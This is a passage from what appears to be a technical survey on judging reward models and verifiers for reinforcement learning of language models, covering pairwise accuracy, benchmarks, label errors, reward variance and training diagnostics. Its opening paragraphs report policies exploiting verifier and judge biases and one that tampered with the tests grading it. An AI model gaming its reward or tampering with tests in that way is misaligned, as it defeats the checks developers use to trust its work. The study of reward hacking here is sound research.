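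Other errors are hard for a policy to learn to trigger. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted any response within a certain length range, its false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and usually the only effect was slower training. The policy exploited the error more when the range was wide or close to the length of its usual responses. A version of Qwen that already followed instructions never wrote the name of the programming language during training, so it was unaffected by the error that had ruined the base model.

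A bias in the reward does less harm if the policy never finds it, so the harm depends on the policy as well as the reward. In a study of rubric judges that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted eight biases. Policies found six of them, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478, and never exploited the other two. A run stopped at step 60 would therefore have given no sign that any of the eight could be exploited.

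A policy can also learn a trick before reinforcement learning starts. In one experiment in the survey, the policy could tamper with the tests that graded it. The researchers first trained six models on another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained such tampering. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

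## How to tell whether a reward model is reliable enough to train on

Before training a policy on a reward model, developers usually measure the reward model's pairwise accuracy. This is the share of test pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[R(x,y_w)>R(x,y_l)\big]$$

where $D$ is a set of test pairs, $|D|$ their number, $y_w$ the better response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the worse one. The term in the sum is 1 if the reward model $R$ gets the order right and 0 if it doesn't. Random scores get 50%. Only the order counts, so a lead of 0.01 is worth as much as a lead of 10.

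### What the benchmarks measure

Several scores in earlier sections come from *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The best reward models of 2024 already scored about 94% on it, which left little room to tell them apart.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from new prompts written by people. It has 1,865 cases in six categories, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026): factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties category, each prompt has one good response and three worse ones, so random scores would put the good one first 25% of the time.

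Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of this drop may come from the format, since picking the best of four responses, as RewardBench 2 requires, is harder than picking the better of two, as in RewardBench. If the scores are normally distributed, a reward model that gets 90% of pairs right will put the best of four responses first about 78% of the time.

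According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), the RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a reward model's scores respond to subtle changes in content but not to style, and the RMB benchmark covers 49 real-world scenarios.

Verifiers need a different kind of test because they judge whether a single response is correct. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions with reference answers, each paired with one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-OSS-120B judged 95.9% of the responses correctly, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B 61.0%. When half the responses are correct, accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is Youden's index, so these scores correspond to $J$ values of 0.92 and 0.22.

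That conversion fails when the test isn't balanced. Yan and colleagues also made a harder version from 1,000 responses on which five language models had split three to two. Of these responses, 709 are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9% with a $J$ of zero. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 62.4%. The rule-based checker Math-Verify scored 76.0% on the hard version and 67.0% on the balanced one, probably because it rejects so many responses.

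A high score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Yan and colleagues turned their questions into pairs of responses and tested ordinary reward models on them without the reference answers. The model with the highest RewardBench score, 93.3%, preferred the correct response in only 63.5% of the pairs, while a specialised reward model that scored 82.1% on RewardBench preferred it in 78.0%.

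### Wrong labels in the test

Some test labels are wrong too. If a random share $\epsilon$ of them is wrong, a reward model whose true accuracy is $a$ gets a measured accuracy of

$$(1-\epsilon)\,a+\epsilon\,(1-a)=\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\,a$$

If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 90% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, so the measured gap between them is 8 points instead of 10. Telling the two models apart then takes about 1.6 times as many test pairs, the same factor as for flipped training labels.

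The ceiling is lower still when each test label is one person's preference. Judging by agreement rates in early preference datasets, 75% to 84% of labels match the majority view, so a reward model that always sided with the majority would score no higher than that. A score of 70% on such data may therefore be only 5 to 14 points below the ceiling.

Systematic label errors are worse than random ones because they can make a worse reward model score higher than a better one. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and that all of these favour a longer but worse response. A reward model that shares this bias and makes no other mistakes scores 100%, while one that is always right scores 90%. A score above the maximum expected with random errors is therefore a reason to check for a shared bias, or for test pairs that leaked into the training data.

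Careful labelling reduces label errors but doesn't eliminate them. At least two people checked each VerifyBench label, and a third settled disagreements. Yan and colleagues print four examples of judge errors, but at least one looks like an error in the label. The reference answer contained $(1+\sqrt5)/2$, and the response had $\sqrt{(3+\sqrt5)/2}$. These are equal, and the judge accepted the response, but the label marks it as wrong. The best judges score 96%, so a label error rate of 1% could account for a quarter of their apparent mistakes.

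### Reward variance

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses that the policy is likely to write:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

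Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two responses that the policy writes independently.

Suppose that a policy writes four responses to a prompt equally often and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score the responses from 0 to 1:

| Response | Probability | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good | 25% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
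| Fair | 25% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Poor | 25% | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Gibberish | almost 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward variance** | | 0.078 | 0.000125 |

Both reward models have perfect accuracy and use the whole scale. But most of Y's scale separates gibberish from everything else, which doesn't help train a policy that never writes gibberish. For such a policy, Y's reward variance is 625 times smaller than X's.

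Low variance slows training because the policy gradient is the average of $(r-\bar r)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, gives

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2}$$

The second factor depends only on the policy. With the plain policy gradient, Y's gradient is 25 times smaller than X's in this example.

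A gradient that starts small could in principle grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen when the variance is low, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. Their first theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a chosen amount. This time is at least of the order of

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

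where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start and the outer average runs over the training prompts. The result covers the true reward as well as the reward used for training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer, and the actual time may be longer than that. The constant in front depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and the network. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

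### Why a less accurate reward model can train faster

The second theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every response. For any starting policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise by the chosen amount. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses incorrectly but raises the true reward quickly.

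This second reward model gives one good response a far higher score than all the others, and ranks every pair of the others in the wrong order. With $N$ responses, the good one appears in only $N-1$ of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the accuracy is at most $2/N$, or 0.2% for a thousand responses. The policy still improves, because it only needs to find one response better than its current average. This takes time at most on the order of one divided by the starting probability of that response.

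Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that inaccuracy helps. The importance of accuracy also depends on the method. For picking the best of several finished responses, no reward model does better than a perfectly accurate one, however little its scores vary.

To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five others on pairs it had labelled. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from this policy and how many from an existing dataset of responses. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores compressed but their ranking unchanged. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

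| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy on each reward for six passes through the prompts, with three runs per reward. The compressed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes, one of the imitations did better than ArmoRM. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imitations and could start to fall, as it does in overoptimisation.

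After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28, and a measure that averaged variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers had deliberately compressed, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general.

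The last two columns of the table show that, of the five imitations, the one trained without the policy's responses was the most accurate on the dataset but the least accurate on the policy's responses. A benchmark built from other models' responses would have ranked it first.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on what the policy writes, so a reward model can suit one policy and not another. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to correct proofs and the same low score to everything else. A policy that never writes a correct proof gets no gradient from it, while a policy that succeeds half the time gets a strong one. In their third theorem, Razin and colleagues use this idea to construct two reward models and two families of policies. Each reward model trains one family quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, even though all the policies start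 with the same average true reward.

They found the same dependence when they trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 models of up to 3 billion parameters on four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, whose RewardBench scores ran from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward because it was too often wrong.

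A reward model can also become less useful during a training run. If it mainly separates poor responses from fair ones, the variance of its rewards will fall once the policy stops producing poor ones.

### What normalising the rewards changes

Variances are comparable only between reward models on the same scale, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without making the reward model any better at telling responses apart. Scaling up the scores also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and it didn't change the results in preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues. They suggest training reward models to leave a wider margin between good and bad responses, but how best to raise the variance is an open question.

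GRPO rescales the rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so with error-free scores, X and Y in the example would give the four common responses exactly the same advantages, from +1.34 for the best to −1.34 for the poor one. But if each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a group of eight contained each response twice, X would almost never give a copy of the best response a negative advantage, while Y would do so 37% of the time.

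For GRPO, the spread of the scores therefore matters relative to the errors, and the signal-to-noise ratio measures this. Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications also hold in experiments with GRPO.

### How well accuracy predicts training results

The evidence is mixed on whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with later performance. RewardBench 2 may be the better test, but such correlations also depend on which reward models are compared. A benchmark that separates weak reward models from strong ones can still rank the strong ones incorrectly.

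Yan and colleagues directly tested how a verifier's accuracy affects training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems using GRPO, with 16 responses per problem, and used language models of different accuracy as the judge. Two judges produced clear gains, but Yan and colleagues warn that weaker ones may make the policy worse. Gupta and Joshi summarise the results by saying that the policy fell below its starting point with judges that were at most 81% accurate and improved with those that were at least 92% accurate.

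| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Implied $J$ | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better |

The experiment doesn't locate a threshold because it included no judge between 81% and 92%, and the threshold might differ for another policy or set of problems. The results don't fit the theory of random errors, which predicts that any judge with a positive $J$ will improve the policy. Either the weaker judges made errors that the policy learned to exploit, or their $J$ was much lower on the policy's responses than on the benchmark.

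Above a certain level of accuracy, a more accurate reward may improve training only slightly. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to compare answers with a reference. On their test set, a 7-billion-parameter version was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a training reward.

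The overall test scores exaggerate the gap between Math-Verify and xVerify on mathematics. Math-Verify got 29.7% of the classification questions and 53.8% of the multiple-choice questions right, but it got 86.7% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 96.4% for xVerify. Policies can also adapt to a strict checker during training. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put their final answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for, which would have reduced how often it rejected correct answers.

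Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) had a judge score responses against a checklist of requirements. The judge was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but training on its scores produced better policies. One possible reason is that a checklist written for a particular prompt leaves less room for irrelevant features, such as style, to raise the score.

### How error rates change during training

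A benchmark measures a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but training keeps changing the responses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier that worked without reference answers accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing. The verifier also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

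That study compared separate models and didn't follow one policy through training. Another study tracked the reward during a run that used the policy's own majority answer as the reference. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi regard a similar fall in accuracy as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a trusted reference answer, because hardly anyone has measured it during training.

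### What to measure

Developers can learn more from a few measurements on their own policy than from a benchmark score. The table shows what to measure for each form of reward the training algorithm receives. A Bradley-Terry reward model belongs in the scalar column because it gives each response a number, even though it was trained on comparisons.

| | Binary | Scalar | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
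| Errors on the policy's responses | False positive and false negative rates | Accuracy on pairs from the same group, and which features go with scores that are too high or too low | Share of wrong choices, and whether they favour the longer or the first response |
| Repeat scoring | Share of verdicts that change | Half the average squared difference between two scores | Share of choices that change, in both orders |
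| Correlation between judges | How often two judges are wrong together | Correlation of their errors within a prompt | How often two judges choose the same worse response |
| Spread within groups | Share of groups with both passes and failures | Variance of the scores, compared with the noise | Whether the ranking stays the same when the judge repeats it |
| Trusted check | Pass rate on stricter tests or checked answers | Average score from a trusted grader | Win rate against the starting policy |

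To measure a verifier's errors, developers need a sample of the policy's responses from the start of training and another from the end, graded by people or by a checker more reliable than the verifier. They need both the false positive and false negative rates, because a verifier that rejects everything can look accurate when most responses are wrong. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses the verifier accepts, is hard to measure late in training because few responses are wrong. If the policy is right 95% of the time, a sample of 400 contains only about 20 wrong responses. A verifier that correctly rejects all 20 could still have a false positive rate of up to 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Developers can get more wrong responses to test by adding harder prompts.

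The sample should also cover many prompts, because verifier failures on the same prompt can be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a second study by Xin, which found a correlation of 0.53 between failures on eight rollouts for the same prompt, perhaps partly because some prompts are harder than others. By the formula for panels of judges, eight such rollouts provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

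Ordinary responses may not reveal an error that the policy could learn to exploit, so developers should also test the reward model on empty and meaningless ones. In tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, single symbols and stock phrases that introduce reasoning led judges to accept answers they should have rejected. The average false positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

Scoring the same response repeatedly shows how much of the error is random and will cancel over many rollouts. If a binary judge flips each verdict with probability $e$, two calls disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so disagreement on 18% of responses means a flip rate of 10%. A rule or a trained reward model returns the same score every time, so repeat scoring can't reveal its fixed errors. Rewording the response without changing its content can expose some of them. In one experiment in Gupta and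 Joshi's survey, researchers trained a policy on a reward model for reasoning steps and then rephrased its responses, which removed 43% of the gain in reward.

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes. To check this, a developer has to use trusted labels to find each judge's errors and see how often they overlap, because any two competent judges will agree on easy cases whether or not they share errors. If each of two judges is wrong on 10% of responses and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1%. If both are wrong on 5%, their errors have a correlation of 0.44, and averaging the two reduces noise about as much as having 1.4 independent judges.

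The spread of rewards within groups shows whether the current policy can still learn from the reward. With a binary reward, it can't learn from a group in which every response passes or every response fails. For scalar rewards, the developer should first subtract the noise variance, since random scores also have a wide spread. For pairwise rewards, the spread of win rates hardly depends on how much the responses differ, so it is better to check whether the judge gives the same ranking when it repeats the comparisons. The spread changes as the policy changes, so the developer should keep measuring it during training.

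The training reward rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error in the reward model, so the developer needs to grade some responses at regular intervals with a trusted method that plays no part in training. If true accuracy falls from 80% to 75% between two checks, each check needs about 560 responses for the difference to equal two standard errors. Fewer may be enough if the policy answers the same prompts both times.

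Average accuracy can still hide damage. Gupta and Joshi report pooled results for three models trained on their own majority answers. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of all the problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%, yet their accuracy stayed flat or rose. A breakdown by problem would have revealed the loss. The checks also have to continue until the end of the run, since some policies in the rubric experiments described earlier took more than 400 steps to find a judge's bias.
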